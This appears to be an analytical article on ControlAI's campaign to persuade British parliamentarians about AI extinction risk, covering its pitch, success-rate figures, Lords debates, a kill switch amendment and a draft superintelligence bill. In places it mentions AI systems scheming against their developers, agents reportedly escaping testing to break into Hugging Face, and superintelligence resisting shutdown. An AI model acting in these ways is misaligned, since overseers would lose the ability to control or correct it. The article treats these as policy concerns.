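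History also supports the campaigners less than they suggest. Torres writes that the pharmaceutical, nuclear and aviation industries all had standards before deployment. But in 1938, American law began to require proof of a drug's safety before sale, after a toxic medicine had killed about a hundred people. Aviation rules followed years of crashes. Nuclear power is the best of the three examples, and ControlAI's guide for supporters uses it to explain that engineers can't add basic safety features to a reactor that is already running. Most safety law came after deaths, which is arguably a stronger point for the campaign, since nobody could pass a law after human extinction.

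García Martínez reports that parliamentarians usually understand the comparison. Her main worry about the examples is that if she mentions a bridge, the conversation may turn to bridges, and she has only 45 minutes.

### Polls, press cuttings and the ask

Parliamentarians have many issues to deal with and are more likely to take one up if their constituents care about it. García Martínez brings figures from ControlAI's polling with YouGov, in which 79% of British respondents supported creating an AI regulator and 87% wanted developers to prove their systems safe before release. She also brings printed copies of recent newspaper articles, which the parliamentarian asks to keep more often than not.

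The polls show that regulation wouldn't be unpopular. But people readily agree that companies should have to prove their products are safe, and the polls don't show how many would change their vote over it. An MP would learn more about that from how many emails the office gets. The press cuttings also help, because they give a lawmaker something to show a sceptical colleague that didn't come from a campaign group.

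The briefers then make their request, which in Britain was for support for the campaign statement. In a mid-2025 reply to a commenter, García Martínez described the policy behind the statement in much more detail. ControlAI wanted an independent regulator and three kinds of licence. Developers would need the first to train any model using more than 10^25 FLOP (total arithmetic operations). The second would require cloud companies with a computing capacity above 10^17 operations a second to track their hardware and know who their customers were. The third would cover applications that made a licensed model more capable. The regulator could also prohibit some kinds of AI, including superintelligence and AI that improves itself.

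A cloud company just above the second threshold would have to run its computers continuously for about three years to train a model at the first (10^25 divided by 10^17 is 10^8 seconds), so the rules would apply to companies much smaller than those that train the leading models. It's unlikely that many parliamentarians heard this at a first meeting, and nobody who signed the statement endorsed it.

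The briefers have since asked for more. ControlAI's British page now invites parliamentarians to get in touch if they want to table its bill, which Pinsent Masons says Sobel introduced. Leahy told a Canadian House of Commons committee that Canada should prevent the development of superintelligence on its soil, because such a system could overpower even the country's national security apparatus. In America, ControlAI asks for a global prohibition on superintelligence and declines to support moratoriums on AI data centres, on the grounds that they wouldn't deal with the extinction risk. Miotti says the group also limits its campaign to superintelligence because it doesn't want to help build a movement against technology in general.

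With a clear request, briefers can also answer the parliamentarian who wanted to know what one person could do. In late 2024 a backbencher could sign, and perhaps put a question to a minister. By 2026 there was a bill to support and an amendment to back. One lawmaker still can't do much, but García Martínez can now tell them what to do next.

### Objections and replies

ControlAI's guide for supporters recommends a technique it calls bridging, in which the speaker acknowledges the other person's point and then moves to the core message. Politicians do this in interviews and presumably recognise it. Bridging keeps a conversation friendly but leaves the objection unanswered. García Martínez's own replies are often, but not always, better.

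One staffer told García Martínez that ChatGPT was only good for chicken recipes, and not very good ones. She found this view fairly common among people who had tried a chatbot once or twice. She replies with concrete examples, and jokes that one robot doing a backflip convinces people better than any polished pitch. Examples of what AI can do are the right response to the objection that it is feeble, and they have improved. Torres's leaflet uses figures from METR, a group that measures the length of the tasks AI can complete. By its measure, that length rose from about three seconds for a 2019 model to 12 hours for one released in early 2026. A lawmaker can accept this and still not see why a capable system would be hard to control, so the campaigner has to return to the earlier argument.

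Some parliamentarians assume that only a conscious or evil machine could scheme. García Martínez replies that a system only needs to recognize that doing what its developer intends isn't the best way to achieve its own long-term goals. This answers the objection, and she sometimes says it before anyone asks.

One parliamentarian trusted company boards to stop a dangerous product, since "that is what boards are for!" García Martínez suggests asking whether boards always work perfectly. Most people quickly agree that they don't, which defeats the objection as stated. A more careful critic would say that a dangerous AI system has to get past engineers, managers, investors, the police and others, and that one of them could stop it even if they aren't all perfect. She doesn't answer that version. Torres adds that OpenAI's board tried to slow the company down and lost within days. The board did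 dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023 and take him back that same month, but it said it had dismissed him because he hadn't been candid with it.

A gloomier objection is that society hasn't even managed to get videos of suicides taken off the internet, so it has no hope of managing something as powerful as AI. García Martínez replies "exactly" and adds that nobody can uninvent a technology after its release, so the time to act is now. This mostly doesn't address the objection. The parliamentarian doubted whether governments can control technology companies, and a government that can't enforce rules later may not manage it now. Torres's leaflet has a better answer, though he makes the point about treaties. Training the most powerful systems takes specialised chips from a supply chain with only a few choke points, so inspectors would have much less to watch than the whole internet.

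China comes up too. When a commenter asked García Martínez why she hadn't mentioned it, she replied that racing to build a technology nobody understands is neither desirable nor inevitable, and that ControlAI was looking for a different approach. Her reply explains why winning the race might be worthless, but not what Britain or America should do if China carries on, which is usually what the questioner wants to know. ControlAI does acknowledge the difficulty on its American page, which says a ban has to cover every actor, including China.

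Torres suggests a treaty that takes effect only once enough countries have joined, so that no country has to stop first and hope others follow. This deals with a large part of the problem, but his precedents are weaker. Manufacturers had substitutes for the chemicals banned under the Montreal Protocol, and the START treaties limited nuclear arsenals without eliminating them. Nobody has offered governments a substitute for superintelligence, and a superpower that expected a military advantage from it would be giving up more than either side did under START.

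ControlAI's *Handling Common Reactions* covers two further reactions. One is that the risk sounds like science fiction. Briefers answer it with examples of experts who wrongly called things impossible, such as the astronomer who ruled out practical flying machines in 1901. The page also quotes the chairman of IBM predicting a world market for five computers, though he probably never said it. The examples show that sounding impossible is weak evidence against a technology, but they don't make superintelligence likely, because plenty of predicted inventions never arrived.

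When people say there are more immediate problems, ControlAI replies that AI companies expect human-level systems within two or three years, and that no other problem will matter if people lose control of them. This is a good answer if the forecast is right. ControlAI also says that nobody has to choose between today's problems and AI safety, but an MP with four staff and a full inbox has to decide every day which problems to work on.

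### Advice on conduct

García Martínez follows the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's observation that people explaining something tend to go one step back when they need to go back two or more. She replaces terms such as "frontier systems" with plain descriptions. She also wants lines that a parliamentarian can repeat from memory, because supporters will have to justify their decision to colleagues and constituents, and will need a better reason than that the campaigners were nice. Another commenter passed on similar advice from civil servants, which was to explain things as if to a 12-year-old and make one key point, or at most two.

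Most of the pitch stays fixed. García Martínez tries out new material on staffers, who ask more questions than their employers and say frankly what they didn't follow. In meetings with parliamentarians, she watches for when they write something down, but doesn't try to read it. She doesn't rebuild the pitch around the news, since questions about last month's summit soon disappear. She is also reluctant to change anything important after a few bad reactions. If she had listened to the first MPs and staffers who saw the campaign statement, she would have removed the word "extinction".

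She had expected meetings with Conservative and Labour lawmakers to feel different, but party mattered less than background, such as whether a lawmaker had studied computer science or had a child working in technology. She gives everyone the same explanation and makes the same request, except that she tells Labour members that "you" promised binding rules and tells everyone else that the government did. She says her reasons for this consistency are practical as well as moral, because parliamentarians talk to each other and a campaigner who tries to please two of them with different messages will lose the trust of both.

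In her 2026 article, she puts competence above confidence. Everyone who visits Parliament to persuade people sounds confident, so confidence counts for little. She would rather admit when a question is outside her expertise, be open about how certain she is, and know her own subject in detail. This suits an opening that relies on other people's authority, since she never claimed to be the expert. But in the same article she states without qualification ControlAI's view that superintelligence can't be developed safely, which fits less well with this approach.

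She also recommends speaking slowly, learning to pronounce people's names, letting them talk, and wearing a suit. She suggests checking one's bag because she has seen security staff delay a visitor's meeting over a can of chickpeas.

### The volunteers' cheat sheet

Torres fits all this into half an hour. His timetable has two minutes for thanks and introductions, five for the people who are concerned, seven for the explanation, eight for solutions, and eight for questions and the ask. The experiments have no slot and appear mainly in the leaflet. He tells volunteers not to "lead with doom" and gives solutions more time than the problem. His sheet also includes García Martínez's complaint about leaving lawmakers with "just a huge problem", so the change may be partly due to her.

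The request is larger than the British one. Volunteers request a classified briefing from the Director of National Intelligence and a policy briefing from ControlAI, and then ask the office to support a ban on superintelligence through the national security agencies, followed by an international treaty. Torres prefers those agencies because they have no duty to promote the industry and can act without waiting for a new law. A congressional staffer could arrange a briefing fairly easily, but the other requests are a lot to ask of someone who first heard about the problem 22 minutes earlier.

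Briefers have scripted replies to eleven objections, which is useful to a nervous beginner, but shortening the arguments has made some of them wrong. ControlAI gives its supporters a quotation in which Amodei says the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation "might be somewhere between 10 per cent and 25 per cent". Torres quotes the range correctly on the leaflet's first page but attributes it to "the CEOs" on the last. The cheat sheet says that experts disagree only about whether the risk is 10% or 50%, and that "even the floor is 10%". It gives no source for this, and LeCun's view alone refutes it. The sheet's most memorable line, that nobody would board an aircraft with a 10% chance of crashing, depends on the same figure.

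The polling claim has also changed. According to the leaflet, 64% of Americans say superhuman AI shouldn't be developed until it is proven safe. The cheat sheet puts "64% support" beside a different proposal, a prohibition through national security agencies. It also lists a success rate of one in three among the lessons from ControlAI's 140 briefings, although García Martínez reported that rate after her first 70 or so.

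Finally, Torres's web page says the advice comes from "140+ congressional briefings". García Martínez actually gave those briefings to parliamentarians and their staff in the United Kingdom, so this is probably an innocent mistake. ControlAI has also briefed congressional offices, but the lessons on the sheet come from its British meetings. A volunteer who tells a congressional staffer that they come from meetings with Congress is making a false claim that the staffer can check with one search.

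## What do the reported success rates measure?

The one-in-three success rate on Torres's cheat sheet dates from May 2025. ControlAI now claims about one in two, and in May 2026 lgonza and a co-author put the figure at 48.5%. Each figure is the share of briefed lawmakers who then agreed to support the campaign statement, and each depends on ControlAI's own records.

### One in three, then one in two

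García Martínez published the older rate, about 34%, on 27 May 2025. Its denominator is the 70 or so parliamentarians she had met by then. Including her eight meetings attended only by staff would lower the rate only to about 31%.

Andrea Miotti's claim that about one in two briefed lawmakers "go on to support our campaign" covers December 2024 to January 2026. lgonza gives more explanation for the 48.5% figure, which excludes politicians who were already supporters before their meeting and anyone who signed without a meeting, either by email or in person before the meeting started. Neither gives the numerator or denominator.

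These rules are sensible. An MP who signed in March can't be converted at a briefing in June, so that meeting is neither a success nor a failure. Leaving out people who sign before the explanation begins is stricter than necessary, since ControlAI did win them over somehow. Suppose 150 lawmakers come to meetings, ten sign before the explanation and 70 sign after it. Counting every signature gives a success rate of 53%. Excluding the ten early signatories altogether gives 50%, and counting their meetings but not their signatures gives 47%. lgonza doesn't specify which of the last two methods ControlAI uses, but either gives a slightly lower rate than counting every signature.

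The rise from a third to a half may reflect a large improvement in persuasion. If the base is García Martínez's 140 first briefings, 48.5% is about 68 signatures. Roughly 24 had come from the first 70 lawmakers by May 2025, which leaves 44. If all 44 came from the next 70 lawmakers, the later meetings succeeded 63% of the time, almost twice as often as the early ones.

But some lawmakers sign months after a meeting. A peer who was briefed in March 2025 and signed in October would be missing from the signatures García Martínez counted in May but included in lgonza's later count. If ten of the 44 were late signatures from the first group, both groups would have converted at 49%, with no change in how persuasive the briefings were. García Martínez follows people up relentlessly, so ten late signatures doesn't seem like many. ControlAI could settle this by reporting how many lawmakers signed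 within, say, three months of their briefing.

### 125 supporters and 160 meetings

According to lgonza, ControlAI's 125 signatories "came from 160+ meetings". Dividing 125 by 160 gives 78%, but this is not a conversion rate because many supporters signed without a meeting, and some of the 160 were second meetings, meetings with staff alone, or the briefing for the Prime Minister's office. Read literally, the quoted sentence also contradicts the explanation of the 48.5% a few lines later, where lgonza writes that some politicians signed without a meeting.

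If the 48.5% rate applied to all 160 meetings, about 78 people would have signed after a meeting and about 47 would have signed some other way. But 160 is probably too high a base. The table also shows the result of applying the rate to García Martínez's first briefings and to ControlAI's own count of the parliamentarians it has briefed.

| Possible denominator | Supporters won in briefings | Supporters who came another way |
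|---|---|---|
| 126 parliamentarians briefed in person by García Martínez | 61 | 64 |
| 140 first briefings, including those for staff alone | 68 | 57 |
| 150 parliamentarians briefed, on ControlAI's count | 73 | 52 |
| 160 meetings of any kind | 78 | 47 |

García Martínez's two figures stop in February and leave out briefings her colleagues gave without her, so the top rows are a little too low. Even so, between 38% and 51% of the supporters seem to have signed without being persuaded by a briefing, which is a lot for a campaign whose reputation depends on its briefings. Constituents' emails explain at most ten of these signatures. García Martínez says supporters' public statements brought in people ControlAI had never contacted, which may account for some of the rest.

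The "one in two" success rate shouldn't be calculated from the totals in ControlAI's *2025 Impact report*, which mentions over 200 parliamentarians briefed and more than 110 British supporters. Dividing the second total by the first gives about 55%, which is roughly right, but the two totals cover different groups. The 200 include lawmakers in Canada and Germany, who couldn't sign the British statement, and the 110 include people who signed without a briefing.

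The definition of the 48.5% has other gaps. lgonza excludes politicians who were already "supporting the cause", which could mean only those who had signed the statement or anyone who had spoken publicly about the danger. If it means only signatories, the rate could include some lawmakers who needed very little persuading. It's also unclear how ControlAI counts an MP who signs after a briefing that only a staffer attended. This matters little in Britain, where only a tenth of García Martínez's first briefings were for staff alone, but it would matter a lot in Washington.

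ControlAI also has a stricter measure. Miotti and colleagues count public declarations by British lawmakers that explicitly mention AI extinction risk or preventing superintelligence, and only if ControlAI had briefed the lawmaker beforehand. They had counted 21. ControlAI had briefed over 150 parliamentarians, so fewer than one in seven had made such a declaration, and the share is even lower if any of them made more than one. This is arguably the better measure, because a declaration is much stronger evidence of a lawmaker's views than a signature under somebody else's text, but ControlAI advertises it less.

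### Lawmakers who never agreed to a meeting

All of these rates leave out lawmakers who ignored or declined the invitation. Miotti writes that the British campaign started with cold outreach to "all lawmakers", but neither he nor García Martínez gives the number of people contacted or the share who accepted.

In the following hypothetical figures, 150 lawmakers had a briefing and 73 of them signed afterwards, a conversion rate of 49%. Only the number of lawmakers ControlAI had contacted to get those meetings varies.

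| Lawmakers contacted (hypothetical) | Share who agreed to meet | Share who signed after a meeting |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 50% | 24% |
| 600 | 25% | 12% |
| 1,000 | 15% | 7% |
| 1,700 (roughly every UK parliamentarian) | 9% | 4% |

If Miotti's "all lawmakers" is literally true, the last row is close to what happened. A yield of 4% would not be a bad result, because an email takes almost no time to send, while a briefing takes two people most of an hour. The rate per meeting is more useful for deciding how to use the campaigners' time. The rate per person contacted is better for predicting how many supporters a new campaign could expect in a legislature of a given size.

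Applying a rate of 48.5% to all 650 MPs would give 315 supporters, 11 short of a majority in the House of Commons. It would be a mistake to expect that many from a round of briefings, since the MPs who agree to meet a campaign group about AI probably aren't typical of those who don't.

It is hard to say how untypical the lawmakers who accepted meetings were. Lawmakers would be more likely to accept if they were interested in AI, had a recommendation from a colleague, or had received many worried emails from constituents. Each of these would raise the success rate among those who came to a meeting. But if replies depended largely on when an email arrived, as García Martínez found, then chance largely decided who came, and the lawmakers she met were more representative than one might fear.

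ControlAI presumably has the records to test whether lawmakers who never replied would sign as often as those it briefed. It could compare lawmakers who agreed to a briefing after the first email with those who agreed after the fifth. If the second group signed about as often, the lawmakers who never replied might be persuadable too. If it signed much less often, the success rate will fall as the campaign reaches more of Parliament.

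Using the conversion rate as a target also creates a bad incentive. Miotti and colleagues would ask a new graduate to raise it, among other numbers, and an easy way to do that is to stop meeting sceptics. There's no sign that ControlAI did this. García Martínez moved from lawmakers with a known interest in AI to cold outreach, which if anything should have lowered her rate. The number of supporters is a safer target because holding fewer meetings can't increase it.

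### What share of parliamentarians have signed?

lgonza and the co-author also state that ControlAI's supporters make up about 8.9% of all parliamentarians. For 125 people to be 8.9% of the total, there would have to be about 1,404 parliamentarians, and there are considerably more than that.

At the time of lgonza's count, the House of Commons had 650 seats, the Scottish Parliament 129, the Northern Ireland Assembly 90 and the Welsh Senedd 60 (it now has 96). These 929 seats would leave only 475 members for the House of Lords, which has no fixed size but has had well over 700 members for many years.

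The most likely explanation is that lgonza and the co-author counted all 125 supporters, including the 32 in the devolved legislatures, but divided by the membership of the two Westminster chambers alone. Subtracting the 650 MPs from 1,404 leaves 754, a realistic size for the Lords. Adding all the devolved seats to the denominator gives a share of 7.4%, or 7.0% with 850 peers instead of 754.

The error is small, but the correct figures are more informative when separated by legislature. ControlAI's supporters include 93 of about 1,404 members at Westminster (6.6%) and 32 of 279 in the devolved legislatures (11.5%). Its success rate is higher where members have less power over its subject, since devolved members can't vote on a UK bill and aren't responsible for national security.

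### The comparison with eight other campaigns

Most people don't know how many supporters a campaign normally gets, so it is hard for them to judge whether 125 in 16 months is a lot. To provide a comparison, lgonza and the co-author looked at ControlAI alongside eight other British campaigns, chosen for variety in method, size, political setting and the commitment each asked for. For each campaign, they estimated how many supporters it recruited, how long that took and how many full-time staff worked on Parliament, and they recorded what advantages it had at launch. They conclude that ControlAI is at or near the top for speed, and that it began with none of six advantages the others had. The text names five of these: founders with inside connections, existing relationships, public feeling on the issue, celebrity support and an established organisation.

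Several of the eight aren't much use for measuring speed. Greenpeace's Climate Vote collected 223,737 pledges from voters, and the Palestine Solidarity Campaign signed up 1,152 local councillors in about two months, but neither was recruiting parliamentarians. The Net Zero Scrutiny Group, with about 50 documented signatories over three years, was a group of Conservative MPs writing open letters rather than an outside campaign. Results UK, a 40-year-old development charity, counts over 375 parliamentarians across the cross-party groups it helps to run. The Conservative Environment Network, a 15-year-old caucus, peaked at more than 130 MPs. Dividing the current or peak membership of these two by their age is a poor measure of how fast they could recruit when they tried.

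The remaining three campaigns asked parliamentarians to back a particular demand. The People's Pledge began in 2011 and sought a referendum on leaving the European Union. Zero Hour has been asking MPs and peers to support a Climate and Nature Bill since 2020. In Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, 412 MPs, or 64% of the Commons, signed an early day motion, a formal statement that the House rarely debates. The counts, periods and staff numbers below come from lgonza. The annual rates for MPs and the ranges per staff member are calculated from them.

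| Campaign | Backers | Period | Backers per year | MPs per year | Staff working on Parliament | Backers per staff member per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125, about 46 of them MPs | 16 months | 94 | 35 | About 3 | 31 |
| People's Pledge | 87, all MPs | About 12 months | 87 | 87 | 3–5 | 17–29 |
| Zero Hour | 246, of whom 192 MPs | About 5.5 years | 45 | 35 | 1–2 | 22–45 |
| Big Ask | 412, all MPs | 3.5 years | 118 | 118 | 10–20 | 6–12 |

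The campaigns' ranking depends heavily on who counts as a supporter. ControlAI recruited 94 supporters a year, slightly more than the People's Pledge and twice as many as Zero Hour. But the People's Pledge figure includes only MPs, while most of ControlAI's supporters are peers or sit in the devolved legislatures. Among MPs alone, ControlAI recruited about as fast as Zero Hour and less than half as fast as the People's Pledge. This comparison is a bit unfair to ControlAI, because its staff gave more than half of their briefings to people who weren't MPs.

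lgonza and the co-author also write that direct briefings won more endorsements per full-time worker than Zero Hour's approach, which relies on pressure from constituents. Their own staff estimates don't settle that. If Zero Hour had two people working on Parliament, ControlAI did better, with 31 supporters per worker against 22. If it had one, Zero Hour did better, with 45.

The paper says the People's Pledge had substantially greater resources than ControlAI, yet it estimates the People's Pledge's total staff at four to six, against nine to 15 for ControlAI. The People's Pledge may well have had more money, since its chairman was a wealthy businessman and Labour donor, but the paper gives no budget for either campaign.

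The Big Ask probably gathered signatures much faster than its row suggests. The row covers the three and a half years from the launch in May 2005 to the passing of the Climate Change Act in November 2008, but an early day motion lapses at the end of the parliamentary session, so Friends of the Earth must have collected the 412 signatures within one session. If that took the 18 months from the launch to the Queen's Speech that announced the climate bill, the rate was about 275 MPs a year.

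Comparing ControlAI's first 16 months with Zero Hour's average over five and a half years also favours the younger campaign, because the most sympathetic lawmakers tend to sign early. By the spring of 2026, ControlAI's recruitment had slowed to about five lawmakers a month, or 60 a year, which is much closer to Zero Hour's average. ControlAI also hasn't been through a general election yet. The Conservative Environment Network fell from over 130 MPs to 49 after the 2024 election. ControlAI's supporters come from several parties, which should protect it from a similar collapse, but it will still lose some of them and have to replace them.

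### Unequal commitments

The campaigns asked for very different things. lgonza and the co-author rate ControlAI's request as a high commitment, the Big Ask's as moderate to high, and the People's Pledge's as moderate. They rate ControlAI's highest because its supporters publicly call for specific and somewhat controversial action on a technically complex issue.

Signing ControlAI's campaign statement isn't a very specific action, though, since the statement names no bill or date. Zero Hour's supporters back a particular bill, which opponents can read and attack. MPs who wanted a referendum on Europe were in open conflict with their leaders, and in October 2011, 81 Conservatives voted for one against party orders. A Labour MP who signs ControlAI's statement is only reminding ministers of a Labour promise. lgonza and the co-author describe signing an early day motion as "essentially adding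 your name to a list", and that description fits signing the campaign statement equally well.

A better argument for their rating is the risk of looking foolish. By 2005 nobody laughed at an MP for worrying about climate change, but the first parliamentarians to sign a text about human extinction from AI had no such protection. In a search they admit wasn't exhaustive, lgonza and the co-author found only one sitting legislator anywhere, the American congressman Ted Lieu, who had signed a statement on AI extinction risk before ControlAI began. The risk was probably real for the first supporters, but it was much smaller for the hundredth.

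ControlAI also had some of the usual advantages, so the claim that it had none is too strong. It did lack contacts in Parliament, which makes its results more impressive. Friends of the Earth had the singer Thom Yorke at its launch, but ControlAI's briefers had a printed list that included Geoffrey Hinton and Bill Gates, which was surely more useful in a meeting about AI. The governing party had already promised binding rules. The previous government had hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in 2023 and set up an institute to study the risks. ControlAI's own poll found majority support for a ban within about three months of the start of systematic briefings, too soon for the campaign to have created much of it.

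### Who made the comparison, and who has answered it

lgonza and the co-author openly declare a potential conflict of interest as members of Torchbearer Community, and they let ControlAI comment on a draft. They also list serious limits to their own work. They warn that signatures aren't policy, and that they can't separate the quality of the method from ControlAI's skill in using it. They also note that the Big Ask and the People's Pledge, which both contributed to real constitutional or legal change, built large public followings as well as lists of lawmakers.

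Nearly every doubtful choice in the comparison favours ControlAI: the inflated share of parliamentarians, the mixing of MPs with other members, the long averaging periods for older campaigns and the generous rating of its request. The exception is the choice of well-known and relatively successful campaigns as comparators, which sets a high bar. lgonza and the co-author also hope to establish "rough base rates", but a sample of successes can't provide them. A funder would want to know how many campaigns collected a hundred signatures and then achieved nothing, and the eight campaigns weren't chosen to show that.

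Their figures support the claim that three people without connections recruited British parliamentarians at a rate similar to that of some successful campaigns. Their broader conclusion, that more funding for ControlAI is among the most cost-effective options for anyone worried about extinction from superintelligence, goes further than the comparison allows, because they compare staff numbers rather than costs and include no other project that tries to reduce the risk from AI.

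They published the assessment to invite criticism, but it drew no early comments on the Effective Altruism Forum. Readers had responded warmly to García Martínez's first article a year before, and nobody asked in the early comments on the forum LessWrong how she had calculated the one-in-three rate. One reader, Charbel-Raphaël, wrote that CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, was seriously considering trying the Direct Institutional Plan in France. If CeSIA tried it and recorded everyone it contacted as well as everyone it met, it could provide a conversion rate that didn't come from ControlAI.

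## What did British lawmakers do next, and how did ministers answer?

On 10 December 2025, the day after ControlAI announced that it had more than 100 supporters, MPs debated AI safety in Westminster Hall, where the Commons discusses subjects without voting on them. Iqbal Mohamed, the independent MP who had asked for the debate, had prepared for it with a different group, PauseAI. In his opening speech, which Westminster Brief reproduces, he thanked two people from PauseAI for their help and encouraged every MP to read the briefing it had sent them. Shockat Adam, another independent, called it "profoundly disappointing" that the government would introduce no AI bill that session. He wanted a comprehensive AI bill and independent oversight, but said that halting AI's progress wasn't the question, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Safety Debate*, which copies the official record.

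Kanishka Narayan, then a junior technology minister, replied for the government, which already had a settled position. Baroness Lloyd of Effra had set it out a month earlier in a written answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). She wrote that superintelligence was much debated but that the possibility "must be taken seriously", and that existing rules already applied to AI. Narayan took a similar line in a May 2026 Commons exchange that turned to existential risk. Westminster Brief records that he pointed to the AI Security Institute (the government body that tests advanced models), to firms that check AI products, and to regulation "at the point of use". Under that approach, the medicines regulator oversees AI in medicine and the financial regulator oversees it in banking, but nobody licenses the companies that build the underlying models.

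### The Lords in January 2026

ControlAI had a more direct part in two short debates in the House of Lords, where peers spoke for a few minutes each and didn't vote. Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative, opened the first on 8 January by asking how the government would keep advanced AI controllable, given the MI5 head's warning about systems that might evade human oversight. He thanked ControlAI for its help with his speech, according to the record at Parallel Parliament (2026). He then called on the government to publicly recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat, prevent its development in Britain, and champion an international agreement to prohibit it.

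Much of what peers said next would have been familiar from the briefings. Baroness Foster of Aghadrumsee explained that AI systems are grown rather than built. Lord Goldsmith of Richmond Park quoted the 2023 extinction statement and Amodei's remark about understanding 3% of how AI works. Baroness Ritchie of Downpatrick credited ControlAI's briefings for her understanding that no technical solution was in sight. Baroness Cass dropped some of her quotations because other peers had already used them. García Martínez had wanted lines that parliamentarians could repeat from memory, and she evidently found some, but speakers didn't always repeat them accurately. Fairfax said Amodei put the chance of AI "destroying humanity" at between 10% and 25%, when Amodei had spoken of something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation.

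Other peers had different worries. Baroness Bennett of Manor Castle, a Green, thought human-level AI was greatly hyped. She talked about a power cut in Berlin, because services that rely on AI fail without electricity. Baroness Kidron was more concerned about Britain's dependence on American technology companies. Baroness Harding of Winscombe suggested a commission like the one Mary Warnock led on human fertilisation in the early 1980s. Warnock's commission proposed a 14-day limit on embryo research when embryos survived in the laboratory for only a couple of days. This is a better precedent for the campaigners than bridges or aircraft, because Warnock set a limit before the science reached it. But nobody has found a limit for AI that is as easy to check as 14 days.

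Lord Leong, replying for the government, said that the AI Security Institute had tested more than 30 models and that up to £15 million would go to research on keeping AI controllable. He repeated that most AI should be regulated at the point of use. Lord Clement-Jones interrupted to ask whether this gave the developers of general AI "a free pass". Leong answered that AI has several layers and the government was still finding out which one to regulate. He accepted that advanced AI had become a matter of national security, but didn't take up any of Fairfax's three demands.

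Three weeks later, on 29 January, the Labour peer Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, who also thanked ControlAI, asked whether the government would propose an international moratorium on superintelligence. His request was a little softer than Fairfax's, since he wanted superintelligence to proceed "only in a safe and controllable manner". Ten peers spoke before the minister, and Parallel Parliament's record suggests they split about evenly. Lord Strasburger called a moratorium and binding international regulation "our only hope", and the Bishop of Hereford also favoured a moratorium, but Lord Patel said moratoriums wouldn't work.

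Most of the doubters accepted that superintelligence could be dangerous. Lord Tarassenko had discussed a moratorium with colleagues at the AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, and thought it "would be unenforceable". He wanted the government to consult on requiring companies by law to submit their models for safety tests, which they currently do by voluntary agreement. Baroness Neville-Jones considered a moratorium highly desirable but impossible in the short term, because she expected the United States to obstruct it while Donald Trump was president.

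Lord Markham, speaking for the Conservatives, raised the most serious objection. He said that building nuclear weapons takes huge plants that other countries can observe, and North Korea still managed it. Superintelligence would be easier to hide, so if Western countries restricted themselves, North Korea or al-Qaeda might build it first. This is a good argument against stopping alone, but Hunt had asked for an international agreement. Markham also underestimated the equipment involved. As Goldsmith had pointed out on 8 January, the most advanced systems need massive data centres and chips made with scarce lithography machines, and al-Qaeda is unlikely to have these. Markham's comparison would be stronger if training became much cheaper. But he also assumed that whoever built superintelligence first would win, which is true only if the builder could control it, and the campaigners deny that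 anyone could.

Baroness Lloyd replied, without using the word "moratorium", that she couldn't speculate about legislation and that Britain's ambition to lead in developing and deploying AI "will keep us safest of all". Hersey (2026), in *UK govt counters AI superintelligence moratorium call with strategic safety push*, reported this as a dismissal of Hunt's call. She has a point that a country has more say over AI if it builds some of it, but that doesn't help much if the danger comes from the systems themselves, whoever builds them.

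Clement-Jones also told the House that more than 100 parliamentarians backed ControlAI's campaign, then immediately listed its proposals, starting with a ban on deliberately developing superintelligence. A listener could easily have concluded that all of them wanted a ban, but the statement they signed doesn't mention one.

On 3 February Baroness Berger asked when the government expected superintelligence to arrive and how it would affect the country. According to Parallel Parliament, Leong replied that some experts believed AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030, and that this would significantly affect the economy and national security. This was still some way short of the formal recognition Berger wants.

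### The kill switch

Sobel also proposed a smaller measure, a "kill switch" amendment to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which tightens security rules for essential services. The amendment would let the secretary of state order British data centres to shut down in an AI emergency, as a last resort. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* describes the group's work with Sobel on the text and reports that over ten MPs from several parties support it. ControlAI was particularly pleased that the amendment would define superintelligence in law, possibly for the first time anywhere.

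The amendment evidently didn't pass the Commons, because in the summer of 2026 Sobel was urging the Lords to take it forward. He did so in PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*, soon after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. The attack exposed a gap in regulation at the point of use, because the agents were still being tested when they escaped and sector regulators had no use of the product to police.

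Clement-Jones and other peers then proposed similar powers, covering AI systems as well as data centres. The Cabinet Office rejected them, telling BBC News that Britain couldn't "simply turn AI off" and that blocking access wouldn't stop people developing or misusing AI elsewhere, as Mondaq reported. This is true, but the powers were meant for emergencies in Britain, where shutting down a data centre could still help.

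A bigger difficulty is that, if the campaigners are right, a kill switch would work only against weaker systems. Fairfax had told the Lords that superintelligent machines "simply would not allow us to pull the plug out", and Sobel wrote that such a system would resist shutdown. Sobel acknowledges that a kill switch has limits. The idea does appeal to people who oppose a ban. Markham rejected a one-sided moratorium, but in the same speech he called for heavy spending on finding out whether kill switches could work.

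### The Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill

Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, helped ControlAI draft the bill that Sobel introduced on 8 September 2026, according to the group's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. ControlAI's draft, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, defines superintelligence in essentially the same way as the version Sobel introduced, though other clauses may have changed.

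That definition depends on whether a system could defeat the human authorities, which the draft lists as the armed forces, government, intelligence services and police. This avoids an argument about how to measure intelligence. But a developer could hardly confirm that a system met the definition without building it, and by then a ban would be too late. Much of the draft therefore covers precursors, the things a developer would need or produce on the way to superintelligence.

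| Precursor | What the draft covers from the start | What the law would do |
|---|---|---|
| Resources | Computing power | Make designated suppliers record who uses it and for what, and make all suppliers report suspected offences |
| Skills | Hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money and developing dangerous technology, all without meaningful human direction | Make developers take precautions against improving these skills, such as filtering training data |
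| Accelerants | AI systems that carry out much of AI research themselves | Make the work a crime, with the same penalties as developing superintelligence |

The main offence would be developing superintelligence, intentionally or with reckless disregard for the risk. Deploying or operating it would also be a crime. An individual could go to prison for life, and a company could be fined £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. The court would normally order the destruction of the model. Neither good intentions nor following a voluntary safety code would be a defence to deliberate development. The prohibition would bind the Crown, so the British armed forces couldn't build a superintelligence either.

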